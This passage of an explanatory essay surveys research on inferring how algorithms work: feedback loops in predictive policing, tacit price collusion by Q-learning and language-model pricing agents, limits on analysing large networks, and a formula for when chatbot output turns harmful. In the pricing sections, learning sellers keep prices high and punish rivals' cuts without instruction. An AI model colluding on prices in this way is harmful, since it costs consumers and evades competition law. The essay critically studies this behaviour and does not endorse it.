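where μ is a background rate and the tᵢ are the times of earlier recorded crimes. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by θω, and this addition fades at a speed set by ω. Crimes that the police never record don't enter the formula.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied a predictive policing algorithm to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated actual drug use from a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. The algorithm mostly selected places that were already over-represented in the police records. It would have sent patrols to black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although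 estimated drug use was roughly equal.

This first calculation had no feedback, because the patrols did not change the records. In a second calculation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police find more crime where they look harder. They added 20% to the crimes observed in every square the algorithm had selected, and used the enlarged records for the next day's forecast. Predicted crime then became more and more concentrated in the selected squares.

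Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime, that it uses crime reports instead of arrests, and that people don't always take drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the Oakland data did include reports without an arrest. The study used drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it. Lum adds that the second calculation doesn't depend on where drug users live, since extra discoveries would distort even a perfectly representative record. That is correct, but the speed of the distortion depends on the 20% figure, which was an assumption.

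### The policing urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the feedback to a solvable model. One officer patrols two areas, A and B. Balls marked A or B in an urn represent the recorded crimes in each area. The same rule applies each day.

1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to that area, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball with the same letter.

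Suppose the areas are identical, the officer finds a crime on every visit, and the urn starts with one ball of each kind. If the first draw is A, the urn then holds two A balls and one B ball, so the officer returns to A with probability 2/3. After a second A, that probability is 3/4. The same run for B is just as likely. After two days, the urn is equally likely to hold A and B balls in the ratio 3:1, 2:2 or 1:3, even though the areas have the same amount of crime.

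Over time, the share of A balls settles to a random value drawn from a beta distribution, a bell-shaped or flat curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends only on the starting numbers. Starting with one ball of each kind makes every final share equally likely, while starting with many keeps the share close to where it began. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If these were the starting numbers, crime in the two areas were equal, and each discovery added one ball, new data would never correct the old record, and the officer would keep going to the first area about 62% of the time, give or take a point or two.

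If the areas differ, let a and b be the chances that a visit to A or B finds a crime, and let x be the share of A balls. On an average day the urn gains xa balls marked A and (1 − x)b marked B. The share x then changes in proportion to

x(1 − x)(a − b).

This is positive when A has more crime, and it reaches zero only when x is 0 or 1. Ensign and colleagues use an earlier theorem about urns to prove that, with probability 1, the officer ends up going only to the area with more crime. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the second area eventually gets every patrol.

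However, "eventually" can be a very long time. Each kind of ball multiplies at a speed proportional to the crime rate in its area, so, leaving chance aside, the number of A balls grows as the number of B balls to the power 10/11. Starting from one of each, B reaches 90% of the urn only when there are 9¹¹ B balls, or more than 31 billion recorded crimes. The theorem is right about the limit, but a police department with such similar areas and a permanent record would never get near it.

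PredPol used only a limited window of past data. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by removing each ball from the urn with a probability of 1% a day. The urn then holds fewer balls, so each new crime changes the shares more and the system shifts faster. The researchers estimated 3.69 drug crimes a day in the first Oakland area and 2.82 in the second. In simulations of 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the first area.

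Crimes that residents report slow the runaway feedback, because residents report them regardless of where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the urn equation for the same two areas settles at 59.9% of patrols going to the first area. A share of 56.7% would match the crime rates, so the feedback still distorts the result, but only by about three percentage points.

The proposed correction is to draw a second ball after finding a crime, and to record the crime only if its letter differs from the first ball's. The urn then gains on average x(1 − x)a balls marked A and x(1 − x)b marked B, a ratio of a:b whatever x is. If patrols go to A 90% of the time, the correction discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. A department could filter PredPol's input this way without changing the program. In simulated one-year runs, PredPol's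 forecasts varied wildly without the filter but stayed around the correct share with it, though they were still noisy.

### How well the urn fits police work

The urn model leaves out much of what police do. Its officer chooses an area at random, with probability proportional to recorded crime, while PredPol sends patrols to the places with the highest forecasts. Patrols in the model don't deter crime. Ensign and colleagues also assume that discovered and reported crimes both reflect the true crime rate, and they warn that their correction may fail if this assumption is wrong.

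That assumption may not hold. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar's group that used only crimes reported by victims. Victims in some districts report less often, and the forecasts missed hotspots there regardless of the actual crime rate. The urn model's correction for patrols would not fix this, because the missing reports don't depend on where the police go.

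Semsar and colleagues also review a simulation by Chapman's group that comes closer to an intervention. The group ran PredPol on artificial crimes scattered at random, and clear hotspots formed after 48 simulated days. When they removed the feedback, no hotspots appeared. Chapman's group blamed the model's assumptions, but Semsar and colleagues object that the experiment changed the data, not the model. They add that the limit of ten patrolled regions could have contributed.

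The best evidence from real patrols comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small target areas, chosen either by the algorithm or by a human analyst. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests were about twice as frequent in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but so was crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the algorithm.

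The trial does not refute the urn model. It used burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report, so crimes discovered by police, which drive the runaway feedback, played little part. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated in the same divisions, so a distorted crime record could have affected both kinds of map. And if the analysts' patrols were already biased, the comparison would not reveal it. Brantingham and colleagues accept this last limit and are pessimistic about systems trained on arrests or on crimes that police find at their own discretion.

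Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days in Baltimore and compared predictive policing with ordinary hotspot policing, which sends officers to areas with high past crime. Both developed feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some set-ups the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result. The algebra of the loop implies that an early difference in the records can grow, but which neighbourhoods get the extra patrols depends on the city's data.

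### Learning to charge high prices

Newer pricing programs don't follow a fixed formula like bordeebook's. They learn from experience which prices are profitable, and economists worry that competing programs could learn to keep prices high together. Firms rarely disclose their software, so Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built a stand-in from Q-learning, a standard learning method. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q, one for each action in each situation, and after every round it updates the entry for the action it took:

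new Q = old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation − old Q).

Here α is the learning rate and δ sets how much future profits count. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by picking one at random.

In the main experiments, two simulated firms chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round's prices. They didn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. After learning, their profits were 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In one typical setting, learning took about 850,000 rounds. With other settings, profits were 64% of the way to the monopoly level for three firms and 56% for four.

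High prices alone don't show collusion, since the programs might have failed to find a better price. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one firm to cut its price for a single round. The other firm responded by cutting its own price, and within about five to seven rounds both were usually back at their old prices. In more than 95% of cases this punishment made the original cut unprofitable. Firms without memory, which can't punish, gained little. These tests are good evidence that punishment sustained the high prices, but they were possible only because the researchers controlled both programs. The researchers considered it infeasible to derive the learning process mathematically.

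### How independent learners become coupled

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, derived such a result for the simpler case of two Q-learners with no memory of past play. In their game, each player has two dollars and either keeps them or puts them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, the payoffs are:

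| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (pay in) | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Defect (keep the money) | 3.8 | 2.0 |

Defecting always gives a higher payoff, whatever the other player does. But in simulations with large g, the learners cooperated most of the time, with brief phases of defection. They can't have been punishing each other, because they had no memory of each other's moves.

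The derivation replaces the many small random updates with their average, which turns the process into a differential equation. Let ε be the probability of exploring, in which case the learner picks either action with equal chance. While both learners prefer to cooperate, and leaving future payoffs aside, the estimates change at the rates

cooperation: α(1 − ε/2) × (its average payoff − its estimate)

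defection: α(ε/2) × (its average payoff − its estimate).

With ε = 0.1, when both learners prefer to cooperate, each updates its estimate of cooperation 19 times as fast as its estimate of defection. The ratio reverses when both prefer to defect.

This difference produces a cycle. While both cooperate, an occasional random defection earns 3.8, so the estimate for defection slowly rises above the one for cooperation. One learner switches, and the other, now earning only 1.8 by cooperating, soon switches too. Both then earn 2, and their estimates for defection fall quickly. But they now rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for cooperation stay near 3.6, the value from when both cooperated. The estimates for defection soon drop below that, and both return to cooperating. Neither spends enough time cooperating alone to learn that it earns only 1.8. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous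 coupling, because the learners explore independently but their errors become synchronised.

In the averaged equation, the cycle shrinks to a point where both estimates are equal and the two movements cancel. Solving for it shows that it exists only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The paper's main proposition and the algebra both show that low exploration sustains cooperation, though two sentences in the paper state this condition the wrong way round. The exploration threshold is 0.67 for g = 1.8, far above the 0.1 or less that researchers typically use, and 0.18 for g = 1.2. The learners always end up defecting above the threshold, while the outcome below it also depends on their starting estimates.

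The equation also predicts how much they cooperate. For g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, they should prefer cooperation about 99% of the time once they reach that point. Across different values of g, the predicted shares closely match those in the simulations.

A second prediction is that if uneven updating produces the coupling, the coupling should disappear when the learners update both estimates in every round, using the payoff they would have earned from the action they didn't take. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such learners find the dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the others do, in any game that has one, provided everyone keeps exploring a little. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had already simulated pricing programs with and without these extra updates and found high prices only without them. The derivation therefore explains a known result, which is weaker support than a successful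 forecast.

The remedy resembles the correction to the urn model of policing. A Q-learner learns only about the action it takes, just as police discover crimes only where they go. Both corrections stop past choices from determining how much evidence each option receives.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test with other learning methods. Two programs that could calculate what every price would have earned reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds. Pairs that learned only from their own results took a median of 600,000 rounds. Most of these pairs did eventually become competitive, so learning only from one's own results doesn't always keep prices high. However, one method, UCB, stayed near the highest permitted price when it played against itself.

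The proof for the two Q-learners assumes that both start with the same estimates. Without this assumption the equations can behave chaotically, and Banchio and Mantegazza rely on simulations to argue that the coupling persists. Their formula for the time spent cooperating also assumes equal exploration rates, so *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations for unequal ones. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) objects to the averaging itself. An averaged equation has no randomness, so it can't explain why simulated learners keep switching at random between high and low prices. Banchio and Mantegazza interpret the resting point as the limit of these cycles, which accounts for the average but not the timing of individual switches.

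### Language models as sellers

A language model that sets prices has no table of estimates to put into an equation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues, who asked whether such models reach high prices without being told to. Bichler and colleagues reproduced the high prices that Fish and colleagues had found, then showed that these prices depend on how the seller uses the model.

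In one setup, the model saw the full history of prices, including its rival's, and set a new price every round. Two such sellers kept prices high. In another, the model saw only a summary of its own results and, every 25 rounds, assigned probabilities to a list of possible prices. Two of these sellers moved to competitive prices. The researchers then changed parts of the first setup one at a time. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history lowered prices most, while asking for probabilities instead of a single price left them high. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each change was tested in only five runs and the results varied widely between runs.

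To explain the second kind of seller, the group guessed a rule and fitted it to the model's outputs, much as Eisen had done with two prices. The rule gives each price k the score

recent profit at k − β₁ × recent failures at k − β₂ × (steps by which k exceeds the usual recent price).

The last term is zero for prices at or below the usual one. The rule makes prices with higher scores more probable, then mixes the result with the seller's previous probabilities. On runs the group had not used for fitting, the rule's prediction of the model's final price was off by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the alternatives. The fitted β₁ was close to zero, so the penalty for failures was hardly needed to explain the downward drift, which came from the reluctance to raise prices.

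The group added the mixing with previous probabilities only after an earlier version of the rule undercut its rivals in 81% of late rounds, compared with 59% for the model. That makes the good fit somewhat less impressive, although they set the strength of the mixing without using the final prices. The rule also doesn't explain the sellers that kept prices high. Those models often wrote that undercutting would provoke the rival, but Bichler and colleagues treat such statements as behaviour to compare with the prices, because a model's explanation may not describe how it set its prices.

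Most of these experiments use identical or nearly identical sellers, which real markets seldom have. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a model of repeated pricing to show that high prices are harder to sustain if one seller cares less about future profits, because that seller has more to gain from undercutting now. This matters in practice because Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares.

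### What the outputs leave open

The three reconstructions differ most in how closely anyone compared them with the real system.

| Case | Observed | Assumed | Check against the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book prices | Both sellers' prices over about ten days | Each program multiplied a rival's price by a constant | New prices matched for a week, but Eisen never saw the code |
| Policing | A published algorithm and police records | How patrols and residents affect the records | A trial measured arrests but not the long-term loop |
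| Learned prices | High prices in simulated markets | Real sellers use similar programs | The experiments covered only simulated markets |

The simplest system gave the firmest result because its outputs were public, exact and frequent. Police records are much harder to use this way because an outsider needs to know about the unrecorded crimes to measure the distortion.

Banchio and Mantegazza point out that the results of coupling between pricing algorithms that learn look just like those of sellers who punish price cuts but observe each other imperfectly. A regulator who sees high prices occasionally collapse and then recover could be looking at either. The difference matters in law because competition policy mostly targets explicit agreements, and coupled learners have neither an agreement nor a strategy of punishment.

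The forced price cut that Calvano and colleagues used would help to distinguish a program that punishes from one without memory. The first should respond in the next round, while the second can respond only as its estimates change. In a real market, an outsider could try this only by becoming a competitor and cutting a price. Even an immediate response would not prove that the rival had learned to punish, because a fixed rule like profnath's also follows every price cut immediately.

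## What limits hand derivation for large models

The developers of a large language model can read every weight, but there are far too many to work through by hand. Hand derivation is also difficult because parts of a network may have no simple description, finding the part that matters can take impossibly long, and a tiny difference at the start of training can change the result.

### Curvature without the full matrix

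The Hessian of a model with 100 billion (10¹¹) parameters has 10²² entries, which would fill 20 billion terabytes at two bytes each. Analysts can replace it with an idealised matrix. Molybog and colleagues did this to explain Meta's 546-billion-parameter run, but the replacement was the weakest step in their derivation. Analysts can instead estimate a few summary quantities, such as the largest curvature.

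Finding the largest curvature requires only gradients, which have 10¹¹ entries. If H is the Hessian and v a direction, the product Hv describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move along v. A computer can therefore approximate it from two gradients, without ever storing H:

Hv ≈ (gradient at θ + hv − gradient at θ) / h,

where h is a small number. Each multiplication by H stretches the part of v along each eigenvector by the curvature in that direction. After many multiplications, v points almost entirely along the eigenvector with the largest curvature. This procedure is called power iteration.

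Suppose the curvatures are 20 and 1, and v starts with equal components in both directions, (1, 1). The first multiplication gives (20, 1) and the second gives (400, 1). The curvature along v is 10.5 at the start, 19.95 after one multiplication and 19.9999 after two. Convergence is much slower when the curvatures are similar. With 20 and 19, it takes about 45 multiplications to make the first component ten times as large as the second, and each multiplication requires computing another gradient.

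A researcher can test a stability threshold using only the largest curvature, but can infer very little from it about what a network computes, because that depends on how all the weights interact.

### Proofs of accuracy and the unexplained remainder

One way to measure how much of a network an explanation covers is to turn it into a proof. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and only about 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

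The group worked out the algorithm from the weights. The attention score rises by about 1.24 when a number increases by one, so each number gets about e^1.24, or 3.4, times the attention weight of the number just below it. The head then copies the number it attends to most, which is usually the largest.

They then wrote programs that read a network's weights and compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The program has to assume that any part of the weights left unexplained lowers accuracy as much as possible. Without any explanation, the program would have to run the network on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Using the explanation reduces the number of cases to check but adds worst-case assumptions.

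| Proof | Operations (about) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate attending from copying, then check combinations of up to three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers as one case | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace the attention scores with one simple pattern, with cheap limits on the error | 2 million | 31.6% |

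The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the work by another factor of 16 lowers the provable accuracy by 25 points. The last proof saves no work overall, because the calculation for the copying step still takes as long as before. The networks' actual accuracy is the same in every row.

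When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same type, the guarantee was tighter for networks that the explanation fit better, meaning those whose attention scores followed the simple pattern more closely. The relationship was loose, though, and in the clearest case it accounted for 41% of the variation between networks.

None of the group's attempts to shorten the proof worked for the copying step. The head has to pass 64 possible numbers through vectors with only 32 entries, so it can't copy them perfectly, but it only has to give the right number the highest score. The group did not fully understand how the weights achieve this and could check it only by multiplying out the matrices in full.

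A more general problem was that a proof must allow for the worst way in which small errors could combine. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and replacing the finished product with a simple pattern leaves only a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately also left small errors, but allowing for their worst combination made the limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was useless.

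In practice such errors mostly cancel, as rounding errors with random signs do. A proof can rely on this only if it gives a reason, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. The errors can combine again at every additional layer, so the problem should get worse in large models. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would be weaker but might work for larger models.

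Later work still uses the idea. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other methods, because a vague or wrong explanation leads to a long proof or a loose guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for the parts of a network that automated methods identify. The networks in the original work lacked the neuron layers and normalisation of ordinary transformers. The group also concedes that the proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about those networks.

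### Searching for the part that matters

A circuit is a part of a network that produces some behaviour by itself. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, and checking a billion of them per second would take 40 trillion years. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a cleverer search could avoid checking every subset.

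For networks made only of ordinary neuron layers, most of these circuit-finding problems are computationally hard. One is to find a circuit of limited size that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input. This problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. It remains hard when the network has only a few layers, and for many of these problems even approximate answers are hard to find.

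Finding a circuit that produces a behaviour can be easy if the circuit doesn't have to be minimal. The whole network produces the behaviour and an empty one does not, so removing neurons one by one, in any order, must break the behaviour at some point. Binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to check, finds such a break in about 20 tests, even among a million neurons. The circuit just before the break still works and contains at least one neuron it can't lose, though it may also contain many superfluous ones. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal.

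A hardness proof shows that some networks are hard to analyse, usually by constructing networks that encode a puzzle already known to be hard. Training may never produce such networks, and researchers have recovered the waves in networks that do modular addition. The proofs also concern finding a circuit, whereas a person who already has a derivation can use it to propose a circuit and test it. Testing it on a given input only requires running the network.

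Adolfi and colleagues chose worst-case analysis because too little is known about trained networks to justify more favourable assumptions. They also point out that practical search methods often return different circuits from each other, or circuits that don't behave like the full network. The problem being hard in practice would explain these results, but so would poor search methods. The proofs do show that a fast tool for finding the smallest circuit must exploit some special property of trained networks or sometimes fail.

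A circuit can match the network on every input someone tries and still fail on others, so agreement on a test set is limited evidence that the right circuit has been found. Overlooking this is a common mistake. Requiring a match on all possible inputs makes the problem different and generally harder.

### Runs that start almost identically

Even a correct derivation of the training rule may not be enough to predict which network training will produce. Suppose two copies of the one-parameter model with loss (λ/2)θ² start with slightly different values of θ. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the difference by 1 − ηλ, so the copies approach each other below the stability threshold and separate exponentially above it. In a real network the curvature changes during training, so nearby runs can separate for a while and then stop separating.

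The rate at which nearby trajectories separate is called the Lyapunov exponent. If it is 0.1 per step, the distance between them grows like e^(0.1t), and a difference of 10⁻⁸ reaches 1 after 184 steps. Making the initial difference ten times smaller delays this by only 23 steps. Systems with a positive exponent are called chaotic, and forecasting them further ahead requires more precise knowledge of their starting state.

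Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, measured how sensitive training is to initial parameters in a network of about 50,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits. They trained pairs of networks whose parameters initially differed by at most 10⁻⁸, using all the data at each step. Training was smooth at low learning rates, but at higher ones the pairs separated exponentially. The loss still converged until the learning rate became too large. The network reached 90% accuracy fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, where nearly every starting point became sensitive, so avoiding this sensitivity altogether would have slowed learning.

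The group then reduced the whole run to one number per step, chosen so that the distances between these numbers match the distances between saved copies of the network as closely as possible. This series still reproduced the Lyapunov exponent, so a summary can preserve how sensitive a system is to small changes in its starting point even when it discards almost everything else. But calculating the series requires saving a copy of the network at every step, which is impractical for large models.

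In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small changes made early in training reliably caused otherwise identical runs to diverge, and that this effect faded quickly when the changes were made later.

Two runs that separate can still reach the same result by different paths. In *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility*, Ly and Gong (2025) studied where runs end. The starting points that lead to an outcome form its basin of attraction. Ly and Gong argue that these basins are "riddled", meaning that every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different outcome, so even a tiny change to the start can change the result. They derived conditions under which this happens.

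*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study on November 5, 2026. Shehata El-Sayed's Arabic newspaper column *فراشة الآلة* ("The Machine's Butterfly", 2026) gives its main figures. The researchers trained about 500,000 networks of various designs in a setting without outside randomness. They found 1,772 different outcomes on one map of starting points for an image classifier. Changing a starting point by a single bit, the smallest difference a computer can store, changed the outcome in about 48% of cases. An identical starting point still gives the same result when nothing else varies.

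A short formula shows how little extra precision helps. Let f be the chance that a start known to within ε leads to an unexpected outcome, and suppose

f is proportional to ε^α.

For basins with smooth borders, α is 1, so halving ε, the uncertainty in the starting point, halves the risk. In the study's simplified two-layer network, halving the risk took 24 orders of magnitude more precision. That makes α about 0.0125, because 10^(−24 × 0.0125) is 0.5. At that value, knowing the starting point ten times more precisely lowers the risk by less than 3%. In the image classifier, the measured α was 0.000 ± 0.002.

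In Alto Adige's *A rendere imprevedibili le IA è una questione di matematica* (2026), Gong says researchers have often blamed such differences on the order of the data or on small numerical variations in the hardware. The study removed both, and the differences remained. Fixing the order of addition, as Thinking Machines Lab did for finished models, would therefore make a training run repeatable only if every bit of its starting state were also the same.

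No practical calculation could predict which of 1,772 outcomes a run will reach. But the networks' behaviour varied much less than their parameters, with predictions differing by only about 2.9% on average. A derivation can still explain what the outcomes have in common. For example, networks trained on modular addition from different random starts learned different frequencies but used the same trigonometric identities.

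Ly and Gong also found that lower learning rates made the outcome repeatable but learning less efficient, which agrees with the result for handwritten digits. They describe riddled basins only as a candidate for an organising principle. Training half a million networks is practical only when they are small, so it is still unclear how well the result describes large language models.

### A formula from one attention head

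Nobody can follow all of a large model's mathematics, so researchers often study one component and assume that the rest behaves similarly. For example, in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (*Patterns*, October 2026), Johnson and Huo started from a single attention head and derived a formula for when a chatbot's answers turn from acceptable to harmful.

In the derivation, the vectors A, B and D stand for the conversation so far, acceptable output and undesirable output, respectively. The head forms c, a weighted average of everything said so far. The next piece of output is B if c · B is larger than c · D, and D otherwise.

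At first c equals A, so the output is undesirable immediately if A · D is larger than A · B. If it is smaller, the head produces B, which then becomes part of the conversation. After n pieces of acceptable output, softmax gives A a weight proportional to e^(A·B) and each B a weight proportional to e^(B·B). The switch comes when c · D catches up with c · B. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

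n = (A·B − A·D) / (B·D − B·B) × e^(A·B − B·B),

rounded up to a whole number.

If A = (1, −1), B = (1, 0) and D = (1.2, 0.7), then A·B and B·B are both 1, A·D is 0.5 and B·D is 1.2. The formula gives 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the head produces three acceptable pieces and then an undesirable one. This happens because each new B moves the average towards B, which has a larger dot product with D than with itself.

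A delayed switch requires B·D to be larger than B·B, which is possible only if the vector D is longer than B. Transformers rescale vectors before attention, so this condition may not hold in a real layer. Johnson and Huo's *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) reports a simulation of a complete transformer layer that includes rescaling. Over 50 random versions, the output switched after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 4 for the bare attention head. However, the simulation's attention matrices were simple selection matrices with a little random noise, so the result is weak evidence about layers with trained weights.

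### The test on seven models

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven open models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. They asked each model whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. For each question, they calculated B and D by averaging the model's internal vectors over six acceptable and six undesirable phrases.

The formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 19 of the 21 cases. Without the two cases close to the border between these predictions, the count is 18 of 19. Press reports differ because Nautilus gives the first count and Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* (2026) gives the second.

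Both numbers overstate the evidence for the formula. For the six smaller models, Johnson and Huo report that always guessing "immediately" would be right in 13 of 18 cases, compared with 16 for the formula. Someone with a 13 in 18 chance of guessing each case correctly would get at least 16 right by luck about 9% of the time.

The test is also partly circular. The formula predicts an immediate switch if, after one generated token, the product of the model's internal vector with D is at least as large as its product with B. Johnson and Huo record the actual switch at the first token where this same comparison favours D. If the comparison favours D at the first token, the prediction and the observation agree by definition.

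As a check that doesn't depend on the vectors, they also had the language model Claude classify 704 sentences written by the six smaller models. Its verdicts agreed with the vectors in 16 of the 18 cases. Both exceptions involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which has almost the same words as the false claim. This is better evidence, but it does not show that the formula predicts harmful advice in particular, because the undesirable category included off-topic and garbled sentences, which models this old and small often produce.

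The evidence from real conversations is indirect. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of earlier content that was undesirable best predicted whether the next reply would be undesirable, while the length of the conversation made no difference. The formula, which they had published 11 months before the logs came out, implies this pattern. But the analysis used message labels instead of internal vectors, so it can't show that competition within attention caused the pattern.

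### One spark plug or one atom

In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* (2026), Wei Xing, who teaches AI at the University of Sheffield, objects that the derivation reduces a huge system to one tiny component, like "explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". Xing also says that the simplified model can't represent safety training, that the tested models are old and basic, and that the results are too weak to support the conclusions.

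Johnson replies that the tested models share the basic design of the most advanced ones and that some of the work used models with billions of parameters. In La Nación's *La IA no distingue el bien del mal* (2026), Johnson compares GPT-2 to a cheap car that works like a Ferrari but is easier to examine. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Johnson also argues that physicists have long explained materials by understanding one representative atom. But Johnson has told FirstPrinciples that the work doesn't explain everything about these models.

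Differences among attention heads weaken the comparison with atoms. One atom can represent a piece of copper because the atoms are alike, but the heads in a network learn different tasks, as they did in the transformer that added modulo 113. Johnson's reply on size also rests on few cases, since only one of the seven models in the timing test had more than a billion parameters.

Xing's objection about safety training is compatible with the formula. Johnson and Huo accept that training could change B and D enough that B·D no longer exceeds B·B, in which case acceptable output would continue indefinitely. They argue that a new topic or a cleverly written prompt could bring the problem back. Whether that happens in a current commercial model depends on its internal vectors, which outsiders can't inspect.

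*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) extends the derivation to several layers and finds that more layers delay the switch. This removes one simplification, but the model still consists only of attention and averages the vectors without transforming them first.

Studying one component is reasonable if an intervention shows the component matters, as Qiu and Yao's substitutions in GPT-2 did. A comparable test here would be to alter particular heads in a trained model and check whether the switch moves by the amount the formula predicts.

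### How much of a network to explain

Johnson and Huo deliberately leave out the details of particular models. They write in the *Fusion-fission* paper that adding them all would amount to rebuilding the AI itself. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks disagree about how complete an explanation should be.

The argument for explaining a model completely is about safety, because any unexplained part could break a developer's guarantee that the model never does something. Testing every input is impossible for a large model, so a proof of the guarantee has to be short, and Gross and colleagues found that short proofs need a detailed understanding of the weights. They left part of a network with only 8,300 parameters unexplained, which suggests that a complete explanation of a large model is still far off.

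Biderman and colleagues think that the finished model is often the wrong thing to study. Most reverse-engineering describes what one model computes, frequently from a single saved copy, without explaining why training produced that computation. They cite work comparing models of different sizes and at different stages of training, which found that the general mechanisms were consistent but the details varied. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's internal activity into meaningful features, can also find different features when they start from different random numbers. A complete description of one model might therefore consist largely of details that arose by chance.

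Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress by what researchers can do with an explanation. Researchers should first be able to predict a property of a model before training ends, then correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the property they want. Reverse-engineering can contribute to this, and Biderman and colleagues consider studies of how circuits form during training to be among the most promising work.

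The sensitivity results support their view, because a full account of one network may not apply to another whose starting weights differed by one bit. But a company gives the same set of weights to millions of people. If those weights contain a dangerous flaw, users are exposed to it even if another training run would have avoided it. A complete account is therefore more useful for certifying a particular model than for understanding how training works.

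The hardness results are a reason to ask narrower questions in either case. A developer who needs to know whether one component causes one failure can test that directly, without finding the smallest circuit or describing everything else.

### The work that software already does

Computers and language models already do part of this work, though people made the main decisions in the cases described here. In the proofs about finding the largest number, software did up to 140 trillion operations per network, but Gross and colleagues had to recover the algorithm, devise 102 ways of turning it into a proof, and show that the number each program computes is always a valid guarantee.

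Johnson and Huo derived the chatbot formula themselves and used language models to classify text. Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude sorted the tokens of sample conversations into the same categories as the researchers had. People also classified the 704 sentences by hand, and their labels matched Claude's in every case. When a language model wrote code for graphics processors, the test for that code also came from an existing explanation.

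In these examples, AI systems label text and write code, but none derives why another AI system behaves unexpectedly. Johnson and Huo also had to choose which phrases define acceptable output and which layer to take the vectors from. The same formula gave wrong predictions when the vectors came from the first layer instead of the next-to-last one.
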